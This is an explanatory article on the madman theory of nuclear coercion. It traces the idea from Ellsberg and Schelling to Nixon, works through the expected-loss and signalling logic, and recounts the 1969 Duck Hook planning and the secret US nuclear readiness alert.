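# Madman theory and cultivated unpredictability in nuclear coercion

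## What does the madman theory claim, and where did it come from?

The madman theory is the claim that a leader can coerce other states more easily if they think him irrational, because they will then believe threats that a sane leader would never carry out. Richard Nixon, US president from 1969 to 1974, gave the theory its name and hoped to use it to end the Vietnam War. Academic strategists had worked out the logic in the late 1950s, while trying to solve a problem that nuclear weapons had created.

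Once two rivals both have second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still answer with a devastating one, starting a nuclear war would be suicidal for either. If one demands a border province and threatens nuclear war, the other has good reason to suspect a bluff, since no province is worth the loss of one's own cities. Henry Kissinger, then at Harvard and later Nixon's national security adviser, saw this problem by 1957. *The "Madman" Rhetoric of Richard Nixon* (Scott, 2005) recounts his observation that reluctance to use the weapons grew with their power. It also cites the writer Jonathan Schell, who thought the problem was most acute in minor crises, where hardly anyone could believe a suicidal threat. A government could therefore own an enormous arsenal and get very little bargaining value from it. A leader who seemed mad enough to carry out the threat might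 make it believable.

### Coercion and its parts

Daniel Ellsberg, the economist who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, began a March 1959 lecture on threats with a bank robbery from the newspapers, which the mathematician Bill Casselman retells in *Daniel Ellsberg and the science of extortion*. A "little old lady" in New York passed a teller a note saying that she had a glass of acid, that she would throw it in his face, and that she had two men in the bank. The teller saw a water glass of colourless liquid on the ledge and handed over $3,420 in a paper bag. The woman dropped the bag on the sidewalk outside and ran away when somebody tried to return it.

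Coercion is getting someone to act as one wishes by threatening harm, which is what the woman did to the teller. It differs from plain force. Thomas Schelling, an economist who shared the 2005 Nobel Prize for his work on conflict and cooperation, pointed out in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the first chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), that a strong enough country can take some of the things it wants without bargaining. A robber who knocked the teller down and emptied the drawer would likewise have used force, but the woman needed the teller to fill the bag himself.

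Deterrence, one of the two forms of coercion, is a threat meant to stop someone from starting something. In *The Art of Commitment*, the next chapter of the same book, Schelling gives the everyday example of pedestrians who deter trucks by walking out against the lights. He also cites Hungary in 1956, where the West stayed out while the Soviet Union put down an uprising. Schelling argued that Western governments thought the Soviet Union strong enough, and likely enough to fight, that Hungary was not worth the risk. In his view, they did not think it was stronger than the West or expect to suffer more than the Soviet bloc in a war.

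Schelling introduced the word "compellence" for a threat meant to make someone stop or undo what he is already doing. The United States used compellence in October 1962 when it demanded that the Soviet Union take its missiles out of Cuba. Nixon used it when he pressured North Vietnam to end a war it was already fighting.

Either form depends on credibility, which is how likely the target thinks the threatener is to carry out the threat. The teller could not know whether the glass held acid, or whether a grey-haired woman would throw it in front of some ninety customers and make her own position far worse, but he thought it likely enough to take the threat seriously.

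The last part, assurance, is the promise, spoken or implied, that the target will not be harmed if he complies. In Schelling's example, a gunman warns that he will shoot if you take one more step. The warning works only if you also believe that he will not shoot if you stop. Similarly, a family has no reason to pay a ransom if it expects the kidnapper to kill the hostage anyway.

### An old trick and a lecture in Boston

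Histories of the madman theory usually start with Niccolò Machiavelli, who wrote in his *Discourses on Livy* (around 1517) that it is sometimes very wise to simulate madness. He was writing about Junius Brutus, who played the fool so that the kings of Rome would think him harmless until he was ready to overthrow them. The link to the madman theory is looser than the quotation suggests, because a leader who follows the theory wants to look dangerous.

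A closer ancestor is the threat of wildly excessive force. In *Did Thomas C. Schelling Invent the Madman Theory?*, an essay for the History News Network, the historian Jeffrey Kimball traces such threats to the second millennium BCE. He quotes a Hittite king who wanted a hostage back and threatened to destroy both the hostage-taker and his land. Kimball thinks rulers and commanders invented the method and professors took it up only later.

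The professors added an account of why it might work. Ellsberg gave the fullest early version in "The Art of Coercion", a series of public lectures for the Lowell Institute in Boston. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg 1968), the printed text of his lecture of 10 March 1959, begins by observing that threats are inherently implausible because carrying one out usually harms the threatener too. It describes four ways round this problem. The threatener can irrevocably commit himself to carrying out the threat. He can risk something he would lose by backing down, as a president does when he stakes his reputation on a public pledge. He can leave the victim unsure what the rational course would be. Or he can appear to be irrational, which Ellsberg said Hitler had managed by actually being irrational.

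Ellsberg gave the fourth method its own lecture, "The Political Uses of Madness", on 26 March. The political scientist Roseanne McManus calls it the first and most complete statement of the theory in *Revisiting the Madman Theory* (2019). Ellsberg imagined a "blackmailer", a leader who makes a demand of another state and threatens war if it refuses. He argued that when war would be ruinous for both, the blackmailer does better if he is "convincingly mad". The victim only has to think war likely enough, not certain, for giving in to look safer, and Ellsberg worked out how likely it must seem.

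### Ellsberg's two kinds of madness

A blackmailer can seem convincingly mad by being unpredictable. Even if he usually behaves sensibly, his victim believes that he is, in Ellsberg's phrase, "at least 1% likely to do anything". Ellsberg therefore thought that a reputation for erratic and senseless behaviour could be an asset, especially against an opponent who will tolerate only a very small risk of war. A leader practises cultivated unpredictability when he deliberately makes his next move hard to foresee to gain this leverage.

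Ellsberg's example was the Rhineland crisis of 1936, when Hitler sent troops into a part of Germany that treaties had closed to the German army. Germany was weaker than France and Britain, but neither resisted. Ellsberg attributed this to the perception that Hitler was unpredictable. Scott explains it without madness, arguing that Hitler correctly judged the British and French leaders to be unwilling to fight. Hitler's success alone can't show which explanation is right.

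The other kind of madness is having extreme preferences, or what Ellsberg called a deviation from "normal" payoffs. This blackmailer calculates well and may be consistent, but he might, for example, give no weight to the harm from war or find any result short of total victory unbearable. Given those values, carrying out a ruinous threat is reasonable for him, and an opponent who knows his values can predict that he will do it.

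The example here is the Sudetenland crisis of September 1938, when Hitler demanded the German-speaking borderlands of Czechoslovakia and Britain and France gave way. The evidence is better than for the Rhineland because McManus examined what British officials said among themselves. Early that month Neville Chamberlain, the prime minister, lamented that the fate of hundreds of millions depended on one man who was "half mad". His ambassador in Berlin wondered whether Hitler had crossed the border of insanity. Yet after meeting Hitler, Chamberlain told his cabinet that he had seen "no signs of insanity". McManus concludes that the British saw Hitler as a calculating man with extreme preferences about bringing Germans under one state, and did not expect him to act randomly or impulsively. She adds that they gave in partly because they believed, or at least hoped, that those preferences stopped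 there. Hitler's threat came with an assurance that they were willing to accept, and he broke it within six months by occupying Prague.

In game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, a leader with extreme preferences counts as rational because he pursues his aims efficiently, however horrible they are. McManus still includes him in the madman theory, since in ordinary speech people do call someone mad who thinks hundreds of thousands of war deaths are a small loss. She defines madness as a departure from normal preferences or normal decision-making that makes a leader more likely to use force, which covers both of Ellsberg's kinds. Abnormal decision-making includes randomness, but she mainly means leaders who act on emotion, especially anger, without weighing the consequences. The definition excludes a leader whose emotions make him irrationally peaceful,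 because few people would call him a madman.

The definition concerns what opponents believe about a leader. How they expect him to behave matters much more than whether he has a disorder, or which one. A sane leader who convincingly acts mad should get the same response as a deranged one.

### Schelling, Kahn and Nixon

Schelling reached similar conclusions. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960, reissued in 1980), he argued that many attributes of rationality are "strategic disabilities" in certain conflicts, because a person who can hear, understand and weigh a threat can be threatened. In *Arms and Influence* he returned to the point, describing it as a paradox of deterrence that it does not always help to be, or be thought, fully rational and in control of oneself. He took an illustration from Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, in which the police leave a London anarchist alone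 because he carries explosives on his body and they believe he would set them off. Unlike Ellsberg, Schelling did not define madness or divide it into kinds.

In *Thinking About the Unthinkable* (1962), Herman Kahn, a physicist turned nuclear strategist, suggested that looking a little crazy might be an effective way to make an adversary stand down.

The name came later, from Richard Nixon, according to his chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman. In his memoir *The Ends of Power* (1978), Haldeman describes a walk in 1968 on which Nixon told him, "I call it the Madman Theory, Bob." Nixon wanted the North Vietnamese to think that he might do anything to stop the war. His people would let slip that he was obsessed with communism, that nobody could restrain him when he was angry, and that he had his hand on the nuclear button. Nixon predicted that the North Vietnamese leader, Ho Chi Minh, would be in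 Paris within two days, begging for peace. Nixon's description mixes Ellsberg's categories, since an obsession with communism is an extreme preference, while an anger that nobody can restrain is a failure of decision-making.

The remark comes from Haldeman's memoir, which he wrote with a co-author and published ten years after the walk, so the quoted words may not be exact. There is other evidence for the attitude behind them. Leonard Garment, a friend and adviser of Nixon's, recalled in his own memoir that before a trip to Moscow in July 1969, Kissinger asked him to give the Soviets the impression that Nixon was "somewhat crazy". Nixon himself wrote in 1981, according to Scott, that an adversary who finds you unpredictable, even rash, will not press you too far.

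Nixon probably did not get the theory from Ellsberg through Kissinger, although Ellsberg repeated two of his lectures in Kissinger's Harvard seminar in 1959. Ellsberg did not believe that his arguments had influenced Nixon. Kissinger joined Nixon's team only after the election of November 1968, so if Haldeman dated the walk correctly, Nixon already had his theory by then. Kimball thinks Kissinger converted to it while working for Nixon, and he names two likelier sources. As vice president in the 1950s, Nixon had watched President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, practise brinkmanship, which meant pushing a dispute towards the edge of war and leaving the enemy uncertain what would come next. He had also studied the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, whom he called the most brilliant world leader he had ever met, and he admired Khrushchev's reputation for rashness, which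 "scared the hell out of people".

### Analysis or advice?

Nixon promoted the madman theory, but the civilian strategists of the late 1950s analysed and criticised it. Kimball looked for one who advocated a madman strategy and, as far as he could discern, there was none. *Crazy Like a Fox?* (McManus 2019) therefore overstates the scholars' role when it describes the theory as one that Nixon and "early rationalist scholars" promoted.

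In his 2017 memoir, Ellsberg wrote that he had never thought the approach "remotely advisable under any circumstances", nor imagined that it would appeal to an American leader. He told McManus by email that he had meant the theory as a warning about how America's adversaries might behave, which fits his choice of Hitler as the model practitioner. Ellsberg had watched Nixon try the method, so he had an obvious motive to remember it that way. But a letter he wrote in April 1959 supports at least part of his claim. In it he complained to the *Harvard Crimson*, the student newspaper, that it had misreported one of his lectures. He wrote that all six lectures were an abstract analysis of threats, and that he had drawn no policy implications from Munich for the crisis then under way over Berlin.

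In 1957, before he worked for Nixon, Kissinger discussed a "strategy of ambiguity" that he thought the Soviets used. He did not want Washington to copy it, because an enemy who cannot tell what you will do may conclude that you will do nothing, and attack. He preferred to raise the pressure in stages and give the enemy time at each stage to assess the risks and settle. On Kimball's reading, Schelling recommended much the same in *The Strategy of Conflict*. Schelling later fell out with Kissinger over the conduct of the Vietnam War.

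Schelling himself doubted the method on practical grounds. He argued in *Arms and Influence* that a government that has to look responsible to its allies and voters can hardly appear impetuous forever about its gravest decisions. Khrushchev may have needed such a shortcut, but Schelling thought the United States was rich enough to make threats whose credibility did not depend on guesses about a president's temper.

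## How could seeming irrational make a suicidal threat believable?

Ellsberg's blackmailer succeeds once his target thinks war is likely enough, and simple algebra gives the probability required. The same algebra helps explain how a frightening reputation can work against a leader, because the target also has to consider what the leader will do after it complies.

### The target's choice

Suppose one state makes a demand of another and threatens war if it refuses. Four quantities matter to the target:

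- *V* is what it loses by complying, such as a province.
- *L* is what it loses if there is a war.
- *r* is the chance of an attack if it refuses.
- *s* is the chance of an attack if it complies.

Both chances are the target's own estimates. The leader's real intentions affect its choice only through what it believes about them.

A target that refuses keeps the province but runs a risk *r* of losing *L*. Its expected loss, meaning the loss multiplied by the chance of suffering it, is *rL*. A target that complies loses *V* for certain and still runs a risk *s* of losing *L*, so its expected loss is *V* + *sL*. Complying is the better choice when *rL* is larger than *V* + *sL*, which is the same as

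(*r* − *s*) × *L* > *V*.

Dividing both sides by *L* shows that the gap between the two risks must be larger than *V*/*L*. Nuclear weapons make *L* enormous, so *V*/*L* is tiny for almost any demand, and a very small gap is enough. This is why Ellsberg could take a 1% chance of war seriously as a bargaining tool.

The leader's own losses in a war do not appear in the inequality, but they strongly affect *r*. Carrying out a nuclear threat against a state that can strike back would hurt the threatener about as much as the target, so a sane leader with ordinary values would not do it. As long as the target is sure it faces such a leader, *r* is zero and the demand fails, however terrible the war would be. The madman theory is a proposal for raising *r*.

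The target's incentive to comply depends on *r* − *s*, the chance of being attacked if it refuses minus the chance if it complies. A leader whose wild behaviour raises both chances by ten percentage points gains nothing, because complying becomes more dangerous by the same amount as refusing. McManus likewise argues that the less a target's actions affect whether it is attacked, the less reason it has to comply.

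### An example with invented numbers

Suppose *V* is 10 and *L* is 1,000, so the target should comply if *r* − *s* is more than 1%. The target is unsure whether the leader is mad. It thinks a mad leader would have a 30% chance of attacking if it refused and would not attack if it complied, while a sane leader would never attack. The chance of attack after a refusal is therefore 30% of the probability the target assigns to madness, which is more than 1% once that probability exceeds 3.3%. A target that is 96% sure the leader is sane and bluffing should still comply.

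Now suppose that the madman might attack even after the target has complied, with a chance of 25%. Complying then lowers the danger from him by only five percentage points. The target has to think madness over 20% likely before it pays to give in, which is six times the earlier figure. The required belief climbs faster as the two chances get closer together:

| Madman's chance of attacking after refusal | Madman's chance of attacking after compliance | How likely madness must seem before the target complies |
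|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0% | over 3.3% |
| 30% | 10% | over 5% |
| 30% | 20% | over 10% |
| 30% | 25% | over 20% |
| 30% | 29% | no belief is enough |

In the last row, even a target certain that the leader is mad gains only one percentage point of safety by complying, which is no more than it loses by making the concession.

The calculation treats a 1% chance of losing 1,000 as equal to a certain loss of 10, but a government facing its own destruction may fear it more than that and give in at lower risks. It also leaves out the humiliation of backing down and the encouragement to other blackmailers, which the government may count and which would make *V* larger than the value of the province alone. The gap between *r* and *s* remains just as important with these factors included.

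### The promise not to attack

In practice, *s* depends on how much the target trusts the leader's assurance. A leader has a commitment problem if he cannot convince others that he will keep a promise later. Ellsberg's two kinds of madness, unpredictability and extreme preferences, do not determine whether a leader has this problem, so McManus adds another distinction. Madness is situational if it is confined to certain issues or provocations, and dispositional if it is part of the leader's character and appears in all situations.

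By her reasoning, a leader does best with extreme preferences about only one issue. For example, he might accept any loss to gain a particular region but be moderate about everything else. The target is then nearly certain that he will fight if it refuses, and it can hand over the region without much fear of a further demand. In the inequality, *r* is close to 100% and *s* is close to zero. British ministers hoped in September 1938 that Hitler was this kind of leader.

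A leader who reasons normally most of the time but might lash out when somebody defies him also has a low *s*. McManus gives Khrushchev in the Berlin crisis as her example. She expects this reputation to help less, because the rage may not come, and some opponents who would yield to certain war will risk a possible one. Suppose the demand in the example were much bigger, so that *V* was 400. The gap in risk would then have to exceed 40%. A leader who was certain to attack after a refusal would succeed, but a madman who attacks 30% of the time would fail even if the target had no doubt that he was mad.

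Dispositional madness raises *s*. McManus calls a leader with extreme preferences about everything a classic megalomaniac, and her example is Saddam Hussein as the George W. Bush administration saw him. His extreme preferences make his threat believable, but they also lead his target to expect more demands. If the target foresees ten demands of the same size, and thinks that one firm refusal would end them, giving in now means losing 100 rather than 10. For the threat to work, the target must then think it over 33% likely that he is the madman who attacks only after refusals, whereas 3.3% was enough before. A leader who makes decisions erratically in all circumstances has a different problem. McManus's example is Muammar al-Qaddafi as the Reagan administration saw him. Such a leader may attack unprovoked, because of a mood swing or a delusion, so the target faces some danger from him whatever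 it does.

McManus predicts that dispositional madness will put a leader at a disadvantage in bargaining, rather than merely bring no benefit. The inequality alone does not support this prediction, since a sane bluffer whom nobody believes also gets nothing. Her argument depends on the target's option to fight first, which the inequality leaves out. If the target expects war with this leader sooner or later, it may prefer to fight before he gets stronger, to remove him or cripple his army. She cites the political scientist Alex Weisiger, who argues that states rarely seek compromise with a leader they consider unusually aggressive, because they do not expect to be safe until he is gone. McManus acknowledges that such a target might still comply to gain time.

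Her predictions rest on a simplifying assumption, which she acknowledges, that opponents know which sort of madman they face. Real governments have to guess, and Chamberlain guessed wrong, which helped Hitler. A leader whose madness is dispositional can therefore sometimes coerce others by making it look situational, at least until he breaks his word.

Kydd and McManus (2017), in *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining*, model the commitment problem formally. Two states bargain over something they can divide in any proportion, and each can try to influence what the other expects it to do. Usually, both would prefer any division within some range to war. A threat is useful almost everywhere in the model because it raises the least a state will accept, which gets it a better deal within that range. Assurances matter only when there would be a war without them. That can happen when the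 two sides place too little value on intermediate outcomes, so that compromise satisfies neither, or when power is shifting between them.

A concession can itself shift power. The Sudetenland contained Czechoslovakia's border fortifications, so giving it up made the country easier to attack, and a state that receives such a concession can attack anyway. As McManus explains the model, a leader who minds the losses of war less can then find it harder to coerce peacefully, because the target hesitates to weaken itself in front of him. Ellsberg counted this attitude to war as one sort of abnormal payoff. The belief that makes a leader's threat more credible therefore makes his promise not to attack less credible. Kydd and McManus also discuss false assurances, using the Sudetenland and Cold War Europe as their two historical cases.

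Military strength similarly makes a state's threats more credible but its promises less so, according to the theory in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, because a state that can easily punish defiance could also punish a target that complied. A strong state can make its promises believable by earning a reputation for restraint, which it does by leaving others alone after they have given in. Being known as generally mad would seem to destroy that reputation, but being known for fury about a single issue might not, provided that the leader has kept his word on other occasions.

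McManus said in a talk on her research that leaders have the most difficulty promising peace when their reputation for madness is very strong. Her statistical work, covered in a later section, suggests that such a reputation does harm because it creates a commitment problem.

### Why theatrics persuade so few

Everything so far takes for granted that the target believes the leader may be irrational. A sane leader who wants to use the madman theory has to create that belief, and his target knows he has a motive to pretend.

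A display of madness should move the target more the more often madmen behave that way compared with sane bluffers. This follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of new evidence. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 of 10,000 leaders are mad and the other 9,900 are sane but would like to seem mad. The target then starts out thinking there is a 1% chance that any given leader is mad.

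Now suppose a leader does something erratic, such as screaming at an ambassador or having an aide whisper that he is drinking. Suppose also that 80% of the madmen would do this, and so would 40% of the bluffers, since they lose little by it. That makes 80 madmen and 3,960 bluffers. Only about 2% of the leaders who behave this way are mad, so the target's belief that it faces a madman rises from 1% to 2%. The target still doesn't give in, because in the earlier example it needed 3.3% to give in even to a madman who reliably leaves compliant states alone.

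Suppose instead that he does something that 80% of madmen would do but only 5% of bluffers, because it is painful or dangerous to a person who cares about the consequences. That leaves 80 madmen and 495 bluffers, so the target's belief that he is mad rises to about 14%. This is enough to win the concession if a madman would keep his promises. But if there is a 25% chance that a madman would attack even after the target complied, the target will concede only if it thinks madness is over 20% likely. To raise the target's belief from 1% to that level, the leader would need an act that only about 3% of bluffers would dare to copy.

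Theatrics that are easy to stage fail to convince because sane leaders can copy them. Repeating them helps less than one might expect. Ten outbursts would be strong evidence of irrationality if each were independent, but a sane leader who has decided to play the madman will stage all ten. Publicity about the tactic makes it even less convincing. Haldeman's memoir described Nixon's plan in 1978, and since then governments have had good reason to ask whether a foreign leader who raves is doing it on purpose.

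Scholars of bargaining and war have long made the corresponding argument about resolve, a state's willingness to fight. A state that moves troops or stakes its reputation in public accepts a burden that an unresolved state would rather avoid, so its signal is informative. Words that carry no such burden may be only "cheap talk". Yet research on diplomacy has found exceptions. *Multidimensional Diplomacy* (Trager 2011) cites work by Anne Sartori in which even a purely verbal threat carries some weight, because a state caught bluffing damages its bargaining reputation. A threat can also be risky to make. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) describes highly resolved states that conceal their resolve, although revealing it would prevent the war, because an adversary who learned of it would probably prepare to fight.

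Threats can have some of the credibility of actions because making them is risky. A leader who talks as if he were ready for nuclear war may drive his opponent to arm, find allies or even strike first. If sane bluffers fear those reactions more than madmen do, they will talk this way less often, which makes such talk better evidence that a leader really is mad. But a leader can gain this credibility only by risking those reactions.

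A leader can also convince others that he is irrational in a way that does not help him. If he attacks a harmless neighbour without provocation, he will persuade them that he does not weigh consequences, but also that giving in to him offers little protection. To benefit, he needs to seem dangerous over the matter in dispute and dependable about everything else, which is hard to convey through rumours about his temper.

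### What happens when sane leaders imitate crazy ones

The example above uses a made-up share of bluffers who copy a madman. In *War with Crazy Types*, Acharya and Grillo (2015) work out how often a sane leader would copy a madman, given that his opponent expects him to try.

The simplest version of the model has a challenger and a defender. The challenger can keep the peace or attack. If he attacks, the defender can surrender or retaliate, and if the defender retaliates, the challenger can accept an armistice or choose total war. Fighting destroys something of value at each step. Two leaders who know each other to be sane will not fight. A sane challenger would accept an armistice if he met retaliation, so the defender would retaliate. Since the challenger prefers peace to an armistice, he would not attack.

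Acharya and Grillo then suppose that the defender sees a small chance that the challenger is crazy. Their crazy leader always attacks without weighing the consequences, and he always responds to retaliation with total war, so the defender does better to surrender to him. This possibility changes how sane challengers behave. If they never attacked, the defender would know that any attacker was crazy and would surrender at once, which would tempt sane challengers to attack too. If they always attacked, the defender would learn nothing from an attack and would retaliate, because the challenger was still almost certainly sane. Sane challengers therefore attack some of the time in the only stable outcome, just often enough to leave the defender undecided between surrender and retaliation.

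In one numerical example, the challenger is relatively strong and has a 1% chance of being crazy. A sane challenger attacks about 10% of the time. An attack raises the defender's belief that the challenger is crazy from 1% to about 9%, and the defender still retaliates about nine times in ten. The overall chance of war is about 10%, ten times the chance that the challenger is crazy, and in roughly nine of every ten of these wars both leaders are sane. Yet a sane challenger does no better on average by attacking than by keeping the peace, because its gains when the defender surrenders only offset its losses when the defender retaliates.

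The full model allows either leader to be crazy and adds bargaining after an attack. The defender offers a settlement, and if the challenger rejects it, the defender chooses between an armistice and total war. A crazy challenger insists on more than peace would have given him, though not so much that the defender would rather fight. A crazy defender makes only a stingy offer and goes to total war if the challenger rejects it.

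In this model, whether a leader gains by pretending to be crazy depends on what each side believed beforehand. When both leaders are very probably sane, both sometimes pretend, and the challenger again gains nothing on average. If the challenger already has a strong enough reputation for craziness and the defender is probably sane, a sane challenger always attacks and does better than in peace. When the defender is likely enough to be crazy, a sane challenger does not attack. A leader therefore gains more from pretending if others already half suspect him of madness. In every case the defender expects to do worse than in peace.

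Acharya and Grillo trace these results to two pressures. Leaders want a reputation for craziness because it brings better settlements, but the reputation loses its value if sane leaders exploit it too often. A challenger would do better if he could commit to pretending less, since his displays would then be more convincing, but nobody would believe the commitment. To discourage bluffers, defenders also make fewer concessions than they otherwise might. The model thus supports the claim that sane leaders have reason to act mad, but it gives little support to Nixon's hope that the act would bring a quick and easy settlement.

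The model also gives the madman easier conditions than he would face in the real world, because the crazy challenger accepts the settlement he wants once he gets it, and the game ends. Acharya and Grillo point out that this rules out crazy leaders who ask for more each time somebody appeases them, so the model leaves out much of the commitment problem. McManus considers its definition of madness narrow and its conclusions correspondingly limited. Pretending to be mad in the model also requires launching an actual attack, not just spreading rumours about a president's temper. The challenger can risk this because he is free to stop at an armistice, which a leader could not count on in a conflict between nuclear powers.

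### Toughness that is real

In *A Bargaining Theory of Conflict with Evolutionary Preferences*, Little and Zeitzoff (2017) examine people whose toughness is real rather than feigned. They adapt a standard bargaining model so that each party's feelings about conflict can differ from its material interests. Some "irrationally" tough parties will reject a low offer even when fighting leaves them with less. Preferences evolve over generations because those who end up with more resources reproduce more. Tough parties get better bargains because others know they have to offer more, but they also get into more wasteful conflicts. Evolution can still favour them if they gain more from the better bargains than they lose in the fights.

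This is the best theoretical case for Ellsberg's extreme preferences, but it is less useful to a leader considering a nuclear bluff. The toughness is genuine, and its benefits come on average over many disputes, but a nuclear-armed state might not survive its first failure. With the invented numbers used earlier, a leader who won 10 in each of 99 disputes and lost 1,000 in the hundredth would end up 10 behind.

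### Running a risk without seeming mad

A sane leader can also make a self-damaging threat believable without hiding his sanity, by making what Schelling called a "threat that leaves something to chance". He starts a process he does not fully control, such as a military confrontation in which an accident or a frightened local commander could set off a war that neither government wants. Schelling compared this to two climbers roped together, one of whom moves towards the edge of a cliff to frighten the other. Nobody would believe a threat to jump, but the ground is slippery and both climbers know that he might fall. The chance of disaster, *r*, comes from the slope rather than his state of mind. If his companion gives in, they can both step back and the danger largely disappears, so *s* can stay low without anyone having to trust a madman's promise. The leader has to accept a real risk of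 catastrophe, whereas one who only feigns madness can, in principle, stop whenever he likes.

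## What did Nixon order in October 1969, and why?

In October 1969 Nixon secretly raised the readiness of American nuclear forces around the world, hoping that the Soviet Union would notice. Most historians think he was trying out the madman theory to get the Soviets to press North Vietnam to settle the war. He ordered the alert after abandoning plans for a bombing campaign he had threatened all summer.

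### The Korean precedent

Nixon believed that nuclear threats had already ended one Asian war, in Korea. He was vice president when the fighting stopped in 1953, and Burr and Kimball (2015) trace his confidence in threats to the story Republicans later told about how the war ended. William Burr works at the National Security Archive, a Washington research group that gets secret government records declassified. His co-author, Jeffrey Kimball, searched for the origins of the madman theory.

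In the Republican story, Eisenhower forced China to accept an armistice by warning that he would otherwise use nuclear weapons. Dulles supposedly delivered the warning in May 1953 through the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru. *Life* magazine printed Dulles's version in 1956. In February 1965 Eisenhower told President Lyndon Johnson that the warning had played a decisive part in ending the Korean War.

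Johnson's secretary of state, Dean Rusk, then had his staff look for evidence. They found signals that someone could conceivably have read as a nuclear threat, but no document that supported a claim as specific as Eisenhower's. According to Dulles's notes, he told Nehru that if the talks failed, the United States would probably make a "stronger, rather than lesser, military exertion" and the fighting might spread. Burr and Kimball doubt that the warnings mattered much even if they reached Beijing, because Mao Zedong had more important reasons to settle. Nixon therefore took his main lesson about nuclear threats from a case in which they may have had very little effect.

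### Warnings and a deadline

Nixon wanted American and North Vietnamese troops to leave South Vietnam together, which would give the South's government a chance to survive on its own for a few years. North Vietnam refused at the peace talks in Paris, but Nixon thought the Soviet Union could persuade it to agree. In February 1969 he told the French president, Charles de Gaulle, that the Soviets supplied 85 per cent of North Vietnam's weapons, according to an archival record published in *Nixon's Nuclear Ploy* (Burr and Kimball 2002).

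The search for a threat began on 27 January, a week after Nixon took office, at a Pentagon lunch with Kissinger, the defence secretary Melvin Laird and General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Wheeler's planners drew up a list of real or feigned preparations that would make Hanoi fear a major new attack. The most drastic option was to feign a move towards nuclear, chemical or biological warfare by sending weapons experts to the Far East while diplomats dropped hints. Laird passed the list on but wrote that its disadvantages impressed him more than its chances of success. Kissinger asked for something less conspicuous because he feared turbulence at home and abroad.

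In March, Kissinger sent Nixon a memorandum that applied the same idea to the Soviets. It proposed making them worry that "we are losing our patience and may get out of control". Kissinger's aide Morton Halperin probably drafted it.

In April Nixon approved a bluff in which the Navy would practise laying mines so that Hanoi would expect it to mine Haiphong, the port that handled much of North Vietnam's imports. Aircraft from the carrier *Enterprise* began practice runs at Subic Bay in the Philippines in May. The exercise failed to intimidate Hanoi, but in August two investigators for a Senate subcommittee learned that the Navy had shipped 1,000 mines to Subic Bay. An officer told them the training was routine, but they did not believe him.

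Nixon had by then set a deadline. On 15 July he met Jean Sainteny, a Frenchman he was sending to Hanoi with an unwritten message. It said that Nixon would resort to "measures of great consequence and force" if the Paris talks produced no valid solution by 1 November, the anniversary of Johnson's halt to the bombing of the North. On 3 August Nixon told the Romanian president, Nicolae Ceaușescu, who had his own channels to Hanoi, that he did not make idle threats.

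Nixon sent his most theatrical warning to Moscow on 27 September, when he telephoned Kissinger, as the two had arranged, during Kissinger's meeting with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Nixon wanted Dobrynin to know that the train had left the station and was heading down the tracks. Burr and Kimball take this to mean that without Soviet help, events in Vietnam could run dangerously out of control.

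### Duck Hook

The "measures of great consequence" were a plan code-named Duck Hook. The Navy's draft of 20 July covered only the mining of Haiphong, using one to three aircraft carriers. Kissinger and his aides decided that mining would not be enough, and by early October the plan included options for bombing urban and industrial targets across North Vietnam. They wanted a short, violent blow whose main effect would be diplomatic. Officers in Saigon working on a parallel plan, Pruning Knife, preferred a campaign with primarily military aims.

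A Duck Hook staff paper of 13 September proposed using a "clean" nuclear weapon, probably meaning one with little fallout, to close three passes between North Vietnam and Laos, and later attacking two railway lines to China with nuclear weapons. Burr and Kimball think this may be the only time that Nixon's White House planners put nuclear options on paper. Anthony Lake, a Kissinger aide, responded with questions about the precedent and about how ready American nuclear forces should be.

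The other is that Duck Hook, the plan for an attack, already included an alert. In late July or early August, Kissinger had sent Nixon an outline in which forces in the Pacific and the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers, would go on heightened alert to show American resolve.

Nixon never launched the attack. On 8 October Laird sent him a severe critique of Pruning Knife, much of which also applied to Duck Hook. Laird argued that the Joint Chiefs had not shown that the campaign would be decisive. Drawing on CIA analysis, he wrote that a blockade would disrupt supplies only temporarily, because Hanoi could use its reserves and import goods overland. The United States might lose more than 100 aircraft in five days, kill many civilians and damage Soviet ships.

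Nixon was also worried about protests at home. Opponents of the war had called a nationwide demonstration, the Moratorium, for 15 October and planned another for mid-November. An attack soon after 1 November would fall between the two, and Nixon feared "horrible results" as anger built up before the second. In late September he asked Kissinger whether they could strike before 15 October instead. Kissinger said they could, but that Hanoi would be confused and think the Americans had tricked it, since the 1 November deadline Nixon had set would not yet have passed. In October Nixon aborted the operation and ordered the nuclear alert instead, which left him with only a display of force to back his threat.

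### What the forces did

Kissinger's deputy, Alexander Haig, telephoned the Pentagon, and by 9 October Wheeler had learned that the White House wanted a set of military actions to convince the Soviet Union that the United States was "getting ready for any eventuality on or about 1 November 1969". The next day Wheeler cabled his senior commanders about a test of military readiness that "higher authority" had requested. The Pentagon named it the Joint Chiefs of Staff Readiness Test.

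| Date in October 1969 | Action |
|---|---|
| 12–13 | Strategic Air Command suspends flying and puts more bombers on ground alert |
| 15 | US forces suspend training flights in the air defence zone around Korea |
| 17 | The White House approves a second, more intense round of measures |
| 18 | Strategic Air Command resumes flying |
| 20 | The USS *Orleck* shadows a Soviet merchant ship |
| 25 | Strategic Air Command suspends normal flying again |
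| 27–30 | B-52s carrying nuclear weapons fly over eastern Alaska (Giant Lance) |
| 30 | The alert ends |

A pause in training flights lets a commander prepare more of his force for war, because a bomber on a training flight can't be waiting on a runway with its weapons loaded. In their cable about Korea, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1969) told air units to use the pause this way and to restore, where feasible, the alert missions that the nuclear war plan assigned to them. The land-based missiles took no part, because they were always on high alert and the Air Force could not make a display of preparing them.

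The Navy sent as many of its nuclear-armed Polaris submarines to sea as it could. Carriers, cruisers and destroyers manoeuvred in the Atlantic, the Mediterranean, the Gulf of Aden and the Sea of Japan. The *Orleck* followed the *Svirsk*, one of the Soviet merchant ships bound for Haiphong, and sent up a small drone helicopter that filmed the Soviet crew noticing it.

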